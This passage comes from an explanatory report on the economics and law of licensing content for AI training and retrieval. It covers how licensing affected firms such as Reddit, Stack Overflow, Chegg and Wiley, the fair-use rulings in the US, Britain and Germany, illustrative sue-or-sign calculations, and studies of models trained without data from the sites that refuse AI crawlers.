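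Peukert and colleagues roughly estimate that releasing the whole library for commercial AI use, without pay or consent, would have halved the flow of new pictures and made them more repetitive. Shutterstock's contributors might react less strongly, since they get a small royalty and can opt out. Still, contributors to the art site DeviantArt published 22% less after it merely added an image generator, according to a study that Peukert and colleagues cite.

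A supplier that sells its old pictures may be able to sell fewer new ones later, and the licence fee doesn't reflect that loss.

### Question-and-answer and study sites

Reddit has done far better than the picture firms. Jia and colleagues put its data licences at $203 million by early 2024, none of which went to the users who wrote the posts. That figure was the total value of contracts lasting two to three years. For 2024, Reddit reported about $115 million of revenue from sources other than advertising, mostly data licences. This was about 9% of its total revenue, which grew by more than 60% that year to $1.3 billion.

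Advertising brought in the rest, so people were still visiting. They go to Reddit partly to talk to one another, which a summary of an old thread doesn't replace. Google also began showing Reddit's discussions much more often in its search results around the time it signed the licence. We therefore can't tell from the growth in visitors how the licence itself affected Reddit, though it clearly didn't do enough damage to stop the company growing.

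Stack Overflow, where programmers answer one another's technical questions, sells something closer to what a chatbot offers. A programmer with an error message wants the fix and usually doesn't care who wrote it. Peukert and colleagues list several studies that found fewer questions, fewer users and fewer or worse answers on the site after ChatGPT appeared. One, by del Rio-Chanona and colleagues, compared Stack Overflow with similar sites in Russia and China, where people had little access to ChatGPT. It found that activity on Stack Overflow fell by about a quarter relative to those sites within six months of ChatGPT's release.

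Stack Overflow's licensing deals can't have started this decline, because ChatGPT came out in November 2022 and the site announced its deals with Google and OpenAI only in February and May 2024. AI developers could already get the old answers without a deal, because users publish them under a Creative Commons licence and the site had long offered them for download. AI may not explain all of the decline. The number of questions had been falling for years before ChatGPT, partly because many common questions already had answers and partly because moderators closed so many new ones.

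After Stack Overflow's deal with OpenAI, some users tried to delete or deface their best answers in protest. Stack Overflow restored the posts and suspended some of the accounts. It could protect its archive but couldn't make users write new answers, and a site with fewer new questions has less new material to license.

Chegg's main business, selling students subscriptions to worked homework solutions, has suffered most. In April 2023 it announced CheggMate, a tutor built with OpenAI's GPT-4 and Chegg's own library of solutions. Two weeks later, its chief executive told investors that ChatGPT was reducing the number of new customers, and the shares lost almost half their value in a day. Revenue fell from $716 million in 2023 to $618 million in 2024, and in the third quarter of 2025 it was 43% lower than a year earlier. Chegg then cut 45% of its staff.

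Chegg started licensing its questions and answers to AI developers only in 2025, after most of the damage to its business was done, and the income was small compared with the subscription revenue it had lost. Students who can get worked solutions free from ChatGPT don't need Chegg's, whether or not Chegg licensed its library. Chegg also blamed Google's AI Overviews for cutting off the search traffic that brought it new subscribers.

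Chegg also had problems unrelated to AI. It had grown very quickly while universities taught online during the pandemic, and its shares lost about half their value in one day in November 2021, a year before ChatGPT was released, when it warned of falling enrolment. Some decline was therefore likely even without AI, but probably not 43% in a year.

Licensing let Chegg and Stack Overflow earn something from archives that were losing value, as it would for a newspaper that expects to close. Such licences look worse than they are because the companies that sign them are already in trouble.

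### Academic publishers

Wiley, which publishes research journals, textbooks and the *For Dummies* guides, reported AI licensing revenue of $23 million for the year to April 2024 and $40 million for the following year. It reportedly made $49 million in the year to April 2026. The $40 million was about 2.4% of Wiley's revenue, while data sales made up about 12% of Shutterstock's revenue in 2023. Taylor & Francis, a rival publisher, expected more than $75 million from AI deals in 2024.

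Wiley's total revenue fell in each of the first two years, mostly because it sold parts of the company, such as its services for universities. Its research business grew by about 3% in the year to April 2025. Chatbot summaries don't threaten journals the way they threaten Chegg, because university libraries pay for most journals under contracts lasting several years, researchers have to cite the original article, and many authors or their universities pay to publish. Wiley's how-to books seem more exposed, since a chatbot can explain how to use a spreadsheet.

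Wiley has also moved from selling its archive to selling access. In October 2025 it launched a gateway that lets researchers search its journals from inside AI products such as Claude and Perplexity. Losing visits to its own site would hurt Wiley less than it hurts a newspaper, because libraries pay for subscriptions wherever researchers read the articles.

Academic authors receive little of the money. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas count researchers who publish with Wiley among the unpaid creators in the deals they examined. Researchers are seldom paid for journal articles anyway, so they lose less than photographers do. Academic book authors have more reason to complain, and in 2024 some who had published with Taylor & Francis objected that nobody had told them about its deal with Microsoft.

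The Publishers Association's 2026 report describes the same shift among British publishers, but the association campaigns for a law that makes AI developers buy licences, so it benefits from showing that the market works. Wiley's accounts support the narrower conclusion that one large publisher has earned tens of millions of dollars a year without visible harm to its journals, and they are weak evidence about a small textbook publisher.

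### Drug, finance and software companies

Drug companies have an easier decision than any of these firms. They sell medicines and use their data only to develop those medicines, so a model that predicts whether a molecule is toxic doesn't take away their customers. The risk for them is that a rival learns which molecules they are working on.

In a project called MELLODDY, which ran from 2019 to 2022, ten drug companies, including Novartis, AstraZeneca and Bayer, used federated learning to train a model together without showing one another their data. Each company trained the same neural network on its own computers, using its own records of how molecules behaved in laboratory tests. It then sent only the resulting parameter changes to a central server, which combined them and returned an improved network for another round. Each company kept the last layer of the network to itself, because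 that layer could have revealed what the company was testing for.

The combined records covered more than 21 million molecules. Every company got better predictions than it did from a model trained on its own data alone, but the gains were modest. They were largest for safety and for how the body absorbs and breaks down a drug, and smaller for whether a molecule acts on a particular target. This suits competitors, who all want to avoid toxic molecules but each want to be the only one to find a molecule that works. In federated learning, parameter changes can still reveal something about the data behind them, so the project encrypted the changes and the server had access only to their sum.

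In September 2025, the American drug company Eli Lilly launched TuneLab, a platform that gives small biotechnology companies free use of models Lilly trained on its own research. In return, the companies help train the models further on their data, again through federated learning. Lilly keeps its archive and gets better models. Because Lilly runs the platform, no AI developer can close it as OpenAI closed Sora.

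Bloomberg, which sells financial data and news, tried keeping everything in-house. In 2023 it trained its own language model, BloombergGPT, on 363 billion tokens of financial text from its archives and about as much general text. The model beat others of similar size on financial tasks. Within months, however, researchers found that OpenAI's GPT-4, which had no access to Bloomberg's archive, did better on several of the same tests. In reading financial text, OpenAI gained more from a much larger general model than Bloomberg did from its private archive. The archive is still valuable for information a general model doesn't have, such as this morning's bond prices.

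Salesforce, the software company that owns the workplace messaging service Slack, instead restricted access in May 2025, changing Slack's terms to stop other companies from copying messages in bulk or storing them for long. This hurt Glean, whose AI search tool answers employees' questions using their employer's messages and documents. Glean told its customers that the change would limit how they could use their own data. Salesforce said the change was for security, but it also sells AI agents that work with Slack messages, so it had a commercial reason to keep a competitor out.

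Salesforce could restrict Glean's access to Slack messages because Glean had nowhere else to get them. An AI company that can't buy Shutterstock's photograph of a sunset can find millions of others, but a company's internal discussions exist only where its employees wrote them. The messages belonged to Slack's customers, but Salesforce only needed to control access to them.

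## How do lawsuits and licences affect each other?

AI developers have already copied newspapers' articles from the open web, so a newspaper can't withhold them as Salesforce withheld Slack's messages. Its bargaining position therefore depends partly on whether the copying was legal. By late March 2026, copyright owners had brought 97 cases against AI companies in the United States, according to a count that Jurcys and Fenwick cite. The developers' main defence is fair use.

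### The four factors

US judges weigh four factors when they decide whether copying was fair. They ask whether the copier had a new purpose (a "transformative" use), whether the work is factual or creative, how much the copier took, and whether the copying harms the market for the work. The first and last usually matter most.

A dispute between Thomson Reuters and the start-up ROSS Intelligence shows how the test works. Thomson Reuters owns Westlaw, a database that lawyers use to search court decisions. Its editors write headnotes, short summaries of the legal points in each decision. ROSS wanted to sell a competing search engine that answered plain-language questions with passages from decisions. Contractors wrote about 25,000 memos to train it, taking many of the questions from Westlaw's headnotes. In September 2026 the Third Circuit became the first US appeals court to rule on fair use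 in AI training. Judge Montgomery-Reeves wrote for the court in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. Ross Intelligence Inc* that ROSS's use was not fair.

*Fair Use Looks Past the Model* (Brinsa, 2026) explains how the court weighed the fair use factors. ROSS's product and Westlaw both helped people find relevant law, so the court called the use "minimally transformative, at best". The headnotes were largely factual, which slightly favoured ROSS. ROSS had copied only a tiny fraction of Westlaw's 28 million headnotes, but it didn't need to copy even those, because it could have written its questions from ten million court decisions that nobody owns. The fourth factor, market effect, favoured Thomson Reuters because ROSS meant to replace Westlaw.

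Unlike most firms described so far, Thomson Reuters refused a licence when ROSS asked for one, because ROSS would be a competitor. It sued ROSS in 2020, and ROSS closed its service in 2021, long before the judgment, citing the cost of the case. The cost of a lawsuit is unlikely to close OpenAI or Google.

### Is a lost licence fee a harm?

A developer that trains on a book without paying might harm the owner in two ways. The model could take readers from the book, or the owner could lose the fee that the developer would otherwise have paid. Counting the lost fee as harm is circular, because the developer owes a fee only if the copying isn't fair use, which is the question before the court. Every copier who doesn't pay deprives the owner of a possible fee, so if lost fees always counted, no copying could be fair.

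A licence that one publisher signs can help another publisher in court, because it is evidence that a market for licences exists. This follows from a 1994 case in which scientists at the oil company Texaco had photocopied journal articles while publishers were already selling photocopying licences through a central agency. The federal appeals court for New York counted the lost fees as harm to the publishers, but only because the market for those licences was "traditional, reasonable, or likely to be developed". That court's decisions bind the judge in the *New York Times* case.

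The Copyright Alliance (2026), which represents copyright owners, used deals this way in a brief against OpenAI. Its examples include Axel Springer's agreement with OpenAI, the *Times*'s with Amazon and Getty's with Perplexity. But Getty's agreement lets Perplexity display pictures, which is different from training on them. Sag makes a similar point about news deals that are mainly for access to paywalled articles. As the market moves towards live access, new deals become weaker evidence of a market for training and stronger evidence of one for retrieval.

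Sag doubts that a developer could license enough text for a leading model. Nobody manages the rights to most of what people have written online, so most of the lost licence fees may be ones that no one could have collected. Sag filed a brief that OpenAI quotes in its own support, so he is not a neutral observer.

A May 2025 US Copyright Office report, which doesn't bind the courts, concluded that some training would be fair use and some would not, as EconoTimes' *U.S. Courts Limited AI Training Fair-Use Rulings to Case Records* summarises. Under the report's approach, unlicensed training counts against the developer where owners offer licences or could feasibly do so. Where the obstacles to licensing are insurmountable, there is no working market to harm. This approach would help record labels, which can point to several signed agreements, more than it would help a local history blogger whom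 no developer has contacted.

### What judges have decided

In June 2025, two federal judges in California ruled days apart in copyright cases about training language models. In a case three authors brought against Anthropic, William Alsup held that training on books was fair use but that keeping a library of pirated copies was not (Techdirt's *Judge Alsup* (2025)). Vince Chhabria then ruled for Meta against thirteen authors, but warned that training without permission would be illegal in many other cases.

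Neither judge counted lost training fees as market harm. Alsup held that copyright doesn't entitle authors to the market for training licences, and Chhabria held that counting fees for a transformative use would be circular. On this view, if training is transformative enough under the first fair-use factor, even hundreds of signed deals would not make lost fees count as harm.

A model can help people produce huge numbers of books that compete with an author's work without copying it. The judges disagreed about whether the resulting lost sales count against fair use. Alsup said that objecting to this competition was like objecting that schools create competition by teaching children to write. Chhabria rejected the comparison because a model lets one person produce far more than any pupil could. He thought this "market dilution" could often defeat a fair-use defence, but found that the authors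 suing Meta had offered no useful evidence of it.

Dilution avoids the circular argument because it concerns sales of the works themselves. But it is hard to prove. Even years of published accounts from Shutterstock and Chegg don't separate AI's effect from other causes, and a newspaper with growing subscription revenue would have even more difficulty proving dilution.

| Decision | Was the training fair use? | Do lost training fees count? | What about lost sales? |
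| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Copyright Office, May 2025 (not binding) | Sometimes | Yes, where licensing is feasible | Dilution counts |
| Alsup, June 2025 | Yes | No | Dilution doesn't count |
| Chhabria, June 2025 | Yes, on the evidence offered | No | Dilution could count, but the authors didn't prove it |
| Third Circuit, September 2026 | No, for a non-generative tool | Yes | ROSS was a direct substitute |

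The trial judge in the ROSS case put the burden of proof on the developer. He ruled against ROSS partly because it hadn't shown that there was no potential market for licensing training data, according to Skadden's *Court Reverses Itself in AI Training Data Case* (2025). The appeals court agreed that a market was "rapidly developing", as quoted in Mills's *AI Training Fair Use Blocked Where Licensing Markets Exist* (2026), even though Thomson Reuters had sold no such licences to others. A firm may therefore be able to claim that a market exists before it has sold any licences.

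Mills's title overstates the ruling, because the court also relied on ROSS's lack of a new purpose and its plan to replace Westlaw. The ruling may not conflict with the California ones. Chhabria did not count lost licence fees as harm when a use was transformative, and the Third Circuit found that ROSS's use was barely transformative. The real disagreement will come when an appeals court considers a chatbot. Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight* reports that copyright lawyers expect an early test.

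A ruling that training is fair use would remove the reason to pay for a licence that covers only training, but AI companies would still have reason to pay for other things. Anthropic won such a ruling in June 2025 and still paid AP for live news in November 2026. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, has told the court in the *Times* case that training was probably fair use but that fetching pages and reproducing them in answers probably is not.

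Some newer suits concern how a developer got the material, so a developer could win on fair use and still lose them. According to Mills, Canadian publishers that sued Anthropic in October 2026 allege that it broke their terms of service and got around technical barriers. Reddit, which can't sue over the copyright in its users' posts, has brought a similar claim against Perplexity, and a judge has refused to dismiss it.

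### What the suits have produced

After Alsup's ruling, Anthropic still faced a trial over the pirated books. He had allowed the authors to sue on behalf of a class of owners, and the final list contained about 482,000 books. The law sets damages of at least $750 for each registered work and up to $150,000 if the copying was wilful, so Anthropic could have owed between about $360 million and $72 billion. It settled for $1.5 billion, or about $3,100 a book, and agreed to destroy the pirated files. The court gave final approval in July 2026.

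The settlement covered past copying only. It gave Anthropic no licence for future training and left owners free to sue over what its models produce. Anthropic therefore paid the $3,100 to avoid a piracy trial, not for the right to train. Under Alsup's ruling, a developer that bought and scanned the same books would have owed nothing beyond the purchase price. Only books registered with the Copyright Office in time qualified, which left out many owners.

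Like Warner Music, *Folha* ended its suit with a commercial deal. It had just announced a separate agreement with Google, according to Tobitt. Neither *Folha* nor OpenAI has published what the newspaper receives, so outsiders cannot tell whether suing got it a better price than negotiating would have.

The *New York Times* considered a deal with OpenAI before it sued in December 2023. Almost three years later, Judge Sidney Stein has not ruled on fair use. Microsoft, in September 2026, and OpenAI have both asked for a judgment without trial. The US Justice Department supported them, telling the judge that training on copyrighted texts shouldn't expose developers to broad liability (Law360's *DOJ Backs OpenAI, Microsoft Fair Use Defense In NYT IP Case*). The news organisations suing them filed their opposition in October.

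*OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the publishers in the case assert rights in 10.8 million works. At the legal minimum of $750 per work, damages would be $8.1 billion. The total could be much lower, because the law treats a compilation as a single work and OpenAI could argue that a whole day's newspaper counts as one.

Getty dropped the main claim in its British case against Stability AI during the trial because it had no evidence that the training took place in the UK. According to the law firm Lewis Silkin, the court then dismissed the remaining copyright claim, holding that the model doesn't store copies of Getty's pictures. Getty has appealed. Unless it wins, developers can largely avoid British copyright claims over training by training their models outside the UK.

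A German court reached nearly the opposite conclusion a week later, in November 2025. It held that OpenAI's models had memorised song lyrics and that this counted as copying. GEMA, which collects royalties for German songwriters, had brought the suit as a test case to push AI developers into negotiating licences.

### Sue, sign or wait

A simple calculation shows why publishers choose differently. The numbers are invented for illustration and don't describe a real case.

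Suppose a developer offers a large publisher $20 million a year on the condition that the publisher gives up its claims for past copying. If the publisher sues instead, the case lasts four years and costs $10 million a year. (The *Times* spent about $11 million on AI litigation in 2024.) The publisher has a 40% chance of winning $400 million, which is roughly what 130,000 articles would bring at Anthropic's rate. The calculation discounts future money at 10% a year, so $110 received in one year is worth $100 today.

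Once the courts have settled the law, the publisher can sell training licences only if developers need them. That is true whichever option it chooses now, so the comparison can leave out later licences. Waiting is then worth zero. Signing is worth the four years of fees, about $63 million today. Suing is worth 40% of an award that is worth $273 million today, minus $32 million in legal costs, which leaves $78 million.

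The small publisher in the table is a hundredth of the size. Its lawsuit is simpler but still costs $2 million a year, because legal costs don't fall in proportion to the client's size. In the last column, it shares a $10 million annual legal bill with 99 similar publishers.

| $ million | Large publisher | Small publisher, alone | Small publisher, in a group of 100 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Licence fee per year | 20 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
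| Legal cost per year | 10 | 2 | 0.1 |
| Award if it wins | 400 | 4 | 4 |
| Value of signing | 63 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Value of suing | 78 | −5.2 | 0.8 |
| Chance of winning needed for suing to beat signing | 35% | None is high enough | 35% |

The small publisher would lose money by suing alone even if it were certain to win, unless the court made the developer pay its legal costs. A court can do that, but a publisher with a 40% chance of winning would still expect to lose about $2.7 million. If it also gets no offer, which is common, it can only join a group or wait. More than 30 US local publishers, with about 400 newspapers, have sued OpenAI and Microsoft together. In Britain, almost 40 independent publishers sent coordinated letters of claim to AI developers in February 2026.

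A US publisher that has not registered its copyrights can claim only its actual loss and the developer's profits from the copying. If that loss was four years of the $200,000 fee, the small publisher would expect to lose about $100,000 by suing, even as part of the group.

Waiting lets a publisher benefit from the *Times*'s case without paying for it, but a publisher generally has to sue within three years of discovering the copying. ChatGPT is now four years old, which may explain why so many newspapers sued in 2026. A publisher that waits too long can still sell future licences, but it loses its claim for past copying.

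The result for the large publisher depends on how long the case takes. If it took six years, about as long as the ROSS litigation, suing would be worth $47 million and signing $87 million. The publisher would then need a 58% chance of winning for suing to make sense. A slow case therefore benefits a developer with plenty of money and gives a publisher short of cash another reason to sign.

The threat to sue can also raise the price of a licence. In the four-year example, the developer expects to pay $109 million in damages from a trial, plus $32 million if its legal costs match the publisher's. Any settlement between $78 million and $141 million leaves both sides better off than a trial and exceeds the $63 million in the original offer. The small publisher can't get a similar increase on its own, because the developer knows the publisher would spend more on suing than it could win.

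A real developer also has to consider how other publishers would react. Losing a lawsuit to one publisher would encourage thousands of others to sue, which is a reason to pay more to settle. But a generous settlement might also encourage them to sue.

### Signing with one developer and suing another

Several large publishers do both.

| Publisher | Has licensed to | Has sued |
| --- | --- | --- |
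| News Corp | OpenAI, Meta | Perplexity, Brave |
| *New York Times* | Amazon | OpenAI, Microsoft, Perplexity, Brave |
| CNN | Meta, Google | Perplexity |
| USA Today Co | Meta, Perplexity | OpenAI |

Publishers seem to sign with developers that offer them enough money and sue those that copy their work without doing so. They don't seem to choose whom to sue by how much business each company could take from them. News Corp licensed its content to OpenAI, whose chatbot has more than a billion weekly users, and sued Perplexity and Brave, which are much smaller. USA Today Co licensed its content to Perplexity and sued OpenAI.

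Suing AI companies that use a publisher's work without a licence protects the licences the publisher has already sold. OpenAI has little reason to renew its agreement with News Corp if Perplexity can use the same articles for free. But publishers can't afford to sue everyone. Getty's chief executive said in 2025 that the company was spending millions of dollars on a single case and couldn't pursue every infringement.

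A licence with one developer can strengthen the case against another. In the example, a deal that raised the chance of winning from 40% to 45% would add about $14 million to the value of the suit, on top of the fee. But the licence also reveals a price, so OpenAI can point to what Amazon pays the *Times* and argue that the newspaper's actual loss is modest. The *Times* can avoid part of this problem by claiming statutory damages for each work, though judges may still consider lost income when they set the amount.

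When publishers are suing a developer, each new training licence costs it more than the fee, because the licence adds to the evidence against it. If the *Times* case is worth $8.1 billion and one more licence makes a loss a tenth of a percentage point more likely, that licence costs OpenAI about $8 million beyond the fee. This is more than the estimated annual value of either of its Indian newspaper deals. The effect probably shrinks as the number of deals grows, since each adds less to the evidence. But the extra legal risk gives developers a reason to buy live access and call the agreement a partnership, even when they would also like permission to train.

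## How much does an AI model lose when a supplier withdraws?

Claims for past copying are a matter for the courts, but a supplier's leverage over the next licence depends on what the AI developer would lose if the supplier withdrew. For a training licence, the loss is how much worse the model would be if it were trained on all the developer's data except that supplier's material. Statisticians call this the leave-one-out value. Legal risk aside, a developer has no reason to pay more than the loss is worth, or more than it would cost to make up the loss from other sources.

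### Ten interchangeable suppliers

Suppose that ten suppliers hold similar material and that a model trained on n of them has a quality of

1 − (1/2)^n.

In a hypothetical formula, the first supplier brings the model halfway to perfect quality, and each further supplier halves the remaining shortfall. The shrinking gains reflect the overlap between archives.

| Suppliers that leave | Model quality | Loss in percentage points |
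| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 99.9% | – |
| 1 | 99.8% | 0.1 |
| 3 | 99.2% | 0.7 |
| 5 | 96.9% | 3.0 |
| 7 | 87.5% | 12.4 |
| 9 | 50% | 49.9 |
| 10 | 0 | 99.9 |

If any one of the ten suppliers withdraws, the model's quality falls by about 0.1 percentage points, so the developer can truthfully tell each supplier that it hardly needs them. If seven withdraw, quality falls by about 12 points. The ten individual losses add up to only about 1 point, although the ten suppliers together account for all of the model's quality.

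The Shapley value, an idea from game theory, instead credits each supplier with the average improvement it would bring if the suppliers joined one at a time in a random order. The first to join adds 50 points, the second 25 and the tenth about 0.1. Since every supplier is equally likely to join at any point in the order, each averages 99.9 ÷ 10, or about 10 points. That is about a hundred times what the developer loses when one supplier leaves.

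If a percentage point of quality were worth $100 million a year to the developer, a supplier could get at most about $10 million by threatening to leave, though an equal division would credit it with about $1 billion. Suppliers could make a much stronger threat by withdrawing together. But each departure makes the remaining suppliers more valuable. After seven have left, losing one of the last three would lower quality by 12.5 points, so each supplier would like the others to leave while it stays and signs a deal.

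Real suppliers can't work out either number. Calculating Shapley values for ten suppliers would mean training a model on each of the 1,023 possible combinations, and even the leave-one-out values would take eleven models. *A Human-Centric Framework for Data Attribution in Large Language Models* (Wührl, Ruckdeschel and colleagues, 2026) points out that commercial developers don't disclose their training data, and that nobody can yet reliably trace a model's output back to the texts that shaped it. Researchers have instead removed the data of whole groups of suppliers from their own models.

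### Models trained without the refusers

A website can tell crawlers, the programs that copy web pages in bulk, to stay away by listing them in a file called robots.txt. In *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?*, Fan, Sabolčec and colleagues (2025) removed every site that refused AI crawlers in January 2025 from a large collection of educational web text, which cut the text by 8%. They then trained two 1.5-billion-parameter models on 100 billion tokens each, one from the full collection and one from the reduced collection.

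The model trained on the full collection averaged 42.5% on ten standard tests of general knowledge and common sense, and the other averaged 42.8%. A third model, whose training data also excluded the sites of 1,158 news publishers (another 4% of the text), averaged 42.6%.

These tests could easily have missed a small loss. On one test with five possible answers, all three models scored about 20%, which is what guessing would give. The reduced model's lead over the full one comes entirely from a test with two possible answers, where it scored 57.5% and the full model scored 52.2%. On the other nine tests, the reduced model scored about 0.3 points lower on average.

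One reason for the small effect is that other sites copy the news. Fan and colleagues looked for long passages that also appeared on the *New York Times* website. They found them in 0.354% of documents in the full collection and 0.267% in the reduced one, so about three quarters of the overlap remained despite the *Times*'s refusal. Some of it was on personal blogs that had reposted whole articles.

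In *The Common Pile v0.1*, Kandpal, Lester and colleagues (2025) used only text that is in the public domain or under a licence that lets anyone reuse it, which is roughly what would remain if almost every commercial supplier withdrew at once. Their eight terabytes include government documents, old books, research papers, computer code and the answers on Stack Overflow and its sister sites. They trained two models with 7 billion parameters each, one on 1 trillion tokens and the other on 2 trillion. Both performed about as well as models of the same size that Meta and others had trained on similar amounts of unlicensed text. The 1-trillion-token model was strong on academic knowledge and code but weak on two tests of everyday common sense. Familiarity with personal blogs, hobbies and sport helps on one of those tests, and the collection mostly lacks such text.

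The comparison makes the open text look better than it is, because some of the rival models date from 2023 and developers have since become better at filtering web pages. Kandpal and colleagues also trained smaller models the same way on several collections of text. A well-filtered collection of ordinary web pages gave the best results on most tests, but the open text gave better results on two tests of academic knowledge.

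The open text is also running out. To reach 2 trillion tokens, Kandpal and colleagues had to repeat some sources up to 16 times. Alibaba's Qwen3 8B, which was trained on 36 trillion tokens, beat both of their models on most tests. A joint withdrawal may therefore reduce a model's performance more as training runs get longer.

Apertus, a Swiss public project, trained models at a much larger scale without the sites that refuse crawlers. Its biggest model has 70 billion parameters and trained on 15 trillion tokens, as many as Llama 3. Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues (2025) report in *Apertus* that honoring the refusals removed about 8% of the English text and 4% of the text in other languages, and that the model still came close to the best fully open models on multilingual tests. The project shows that a capable model is possible without those sites. But they didn't train a comparison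 model on the full collection, so we don't know how much performance was lost by excluding them.

No developer of a leading commercial model appears to have published a comparison of the model trained with and without one supplier's data, which would mean paying for the training run twice. Results from small models may not carry over to larger ones. Larger models memorise more of their training data, as Fan and colleagues note, so they could lose more when an archive is withdrawn. But they are also trained on more sources that repeat the same facts, which would reduce the loss.

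### Fields and languages with few substitutes

In the formula, a supplier matters more when fewer others hold the same material. If only two firms cover a subject, losing one lowers quality from 75% to 50%. Norwegian is close to this, because it has far less text than English and a few groups publish much of it.

Norway's government asked the National Library for evidence for a scheme to compensate authors. The library has digitised almost all Norwegian books and about 85% of the newspapers. De la Rosa, Mikhailov and colleagues (2024), in *The Impact of Copyrighted Material on Large Language Models*, trained 17 models of 7 billion parameters each and compared them on 28 tasks, such as translation, summarising and answering questions. A model whose training data included protected books and newspapers scored 6.73% higher on average than one trained without them. Some of the gain may come from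 having more varied text of any kind, because training went through the smaller collection, which lacked the protected works, about three times and the larger one only twice.

The researchers then gave the weaker model extra training on different types of material. Newspapers raised its score by 6.37% and nonfiction books by 3.22%, but the two together raised it by only 6.52%. The books would therefore add only 0.15 percentage points for a developer that already had the newspapers, while the newspapers would add 3.3 for one that already had the books. These two leave-one-out values add up to 3.45, about half of the joint gain, while a Shapley division would assign about 4.8 points to the newspapers and 1.7 to the books. Part of the overlap may come from the study's design, since every model got the same amount of extra training regardless of how much new text it had. Fiction lowered the score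 by 1.4% but made the model's own writing more varied.

The advantage of the protected works nearly vanished when de la Rosa and colleagues started from Mistral 7B, a model trained mostly on English. The model may have learned enough from other text that the Norwegian material mattered less, or it may already have trained on some of the same articles. The researchers couldn't tell which, because Mistral, the company that made the model, hasn't disclosed its training data. Either way, a developer that starts with a strong general model has less reason to pay for such works.

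Medicine was the exception in the experiments by Fan and colleagues. They took a model already trained on 1.6 trillion tokens without the refusing sites and continued its training, with or without text from medical sites such as WebMD and the journal publisher BioMed Central. The medical text raised scores from 61.4% to 63.0% on questions about biomedical research and from 44.5% to 46.9% on public health and science claims. Adding refusing news sites didn't help with questions drawn from Reuters articles. But the medical sites contributed about ten times as much text as the news sites, and in a shorter training run the medical text made no clear difference. The results are weak evidence that a medical publisher has more leverage than a newspaper.

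### Retrieval gaps show the same day

A gap in training data affects users only when the developer releases its next model, whereas a gap in the sources used for retrieval affects them as soon as someone asks a question that the missing article would have answered.

Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, asked six chatbots 2,100 multiple-choice questions about BBC stories, usually within a day of publication, over two weeks in February 2026. On questions about the United States and Canada, turning off web search lowered scores by 31 to 46 percentage points, to between 51% and 61%. Guessing would give 20%. Across all questions, more than 70% of the chatbots' errors came from finding nothing useful or finding a different source with different details.

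Losing retrieval entirely is therefore far more damaging than any loss in the training experiments, but losing one supplier may still matter little. GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet almost never cited the BBC, which restricts AI crawlers. Every question came from a BBC story, but they still answered 85% and 90% correctly because other outlets had reported the same facts. Grok 4 cited the BBC in 28.5% of its answers and scored 95%. Some of its lead may come from the BBC, but Gemini 3 Flash did slightly better while citing the BBC less.

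Substitutes were scarcer for news in Hindi, where the chatbots averaged 79%, compared with 89% to 91% for the other five languages. The chatbots often turned to English sources that gave different details. For example, a BBC Hindi article gave Indians' share of the world's merchant sailors as 7%, while the English sources the chatbots found gave 10% to 12%. Many of the failures concerned village-level events or statements by people the English-language press rarely covers. The test itself probably explains some of the gap, because the researchers sent their questions from servers in the United States, which may have favoured English results.

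If many good sources withdraw, a chatbot may also find worse ones in their place. *Is Misinformation More Open?* (2025) found that rules against AI crawlers are less common on misinformation sites than on reputable news sites. *Who sets the consent signal?* (2026) cites a comparison in which 60% of reputable news sites with a robots.txt file refused at least one AI crawler, compared with 9.1% of misinformation sites. A developer can leave unreliable sites out of its search results, but it still needs an accurate source to use instead.

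### Content that has already trained a model

A supplier that ends a training licence can't remove its articles from the model, because the parameters they changed also store what the model learned from other texts. Researchers are developing "unlearning" methods that try to remove the influence of particular texts, but the sure way is to train a new model without them.

The Norwegian researchers had to retrain their models. They had permission to use some newspapers for language technology, and they planned to release the models that didn't use the other protected works. After seeing the results, some rights holders argued that the old agreements needed a new interpretation for generative AI. The researchers withheld those models, removed about 1 billion words of newspaper text and trained new ones, which performed about as well. Training the original model from scratch had taken about 50,000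 hours of computing on specialised chips. A leading commercial model would take far more, so a supplier's change of mind usually affects only the next model.

A supplier's withdrawal may have little effect even on models trained afterwards. Developers often build their training collections from copies of the web made over many years, and each copy typically leaves out only the sites that were blocking crawlers on the day it was made. A newspaper that blocked crawlers in 2024 can still be in a collection through a copy made in 2019. The Apertus model is unusual because its training data leaves out sites that were blocking crawlers in January 2025, even from copies made as far back as 2013.

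Developers can also make a model less likely to reproduce its training text. Hernández-Cano and colleagues trained Apertus with a method that ignores some tokens when adjusting the parameters, so the model can't easily memorize long passages but can still learn the facts in them. The method lowers the legal risk of training on an archive without giving the archive's owner more leverage.

### What blocking costs the publisher

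Many publishers have tried withdrawing anyway. *Who sets the consent signal?* cites a count in which 48% of the top news sites in ten countries blocked OpenAI's crawlers by the end of 2023. *More News Sites Default To Blocking AI Crawlers* (Southern, June 2026) reported that Reuters and *Time* now block AI bots by default and admit only those they approve. Not every refusal is a deliberate threat, however, because website software writes at least a tenth of robots.txt files.

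Zhao and Berman studied how visits to publishers' sites changed after the publishers blocked AI crawlers. Their main sample is 30 newspaper sites. About 75% of the top publishers blocked the crawlers at various times from mid-2023. They compared the change in weekly visits at each site that blocked with the change over the same weeks at sites that hadn't blocked yet or never did. Visits fell by about 7% relative to the comparison sites within six weeks.

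The missing visitors may have been bots, since two of the data sources estimate traffic from all visitors. Zhao and Berman therefore also used a panel that records the browsing of American households. Traffic in the panel fell by a similar amount, about 7%, but the estimate is too imprecise to rule out zero effect on human readers. Their estimates for smaller publishers were also negative and imprecise.

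Publishers also chose when to block. If the first to block were those whose traffic was about to fall anyway, the estimated effect of blocking would include a decline that blocking didn't cause. By the end, three quarters of the top publishers were blocking, so few remained for comparison.

The size of the effect is also hard to explain. Chatbots sent publishers very few visitors before May 2024, when the study's main data end, so lost clicks can't account for much of it. Zhao and Berman think people visited the newspapers directly less often because they saw their names less often in AI answers. But a 7% fall within six weeks seems too fast for that, especially as existing models had already trained on the archives. Some publishers lifted their blocks in 2024, perhaps because they regretted them, though others may have signed a licence. The data also end just as Google introduced AI Overviews,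 so they are weak evidence of how blocking affects publishers now.

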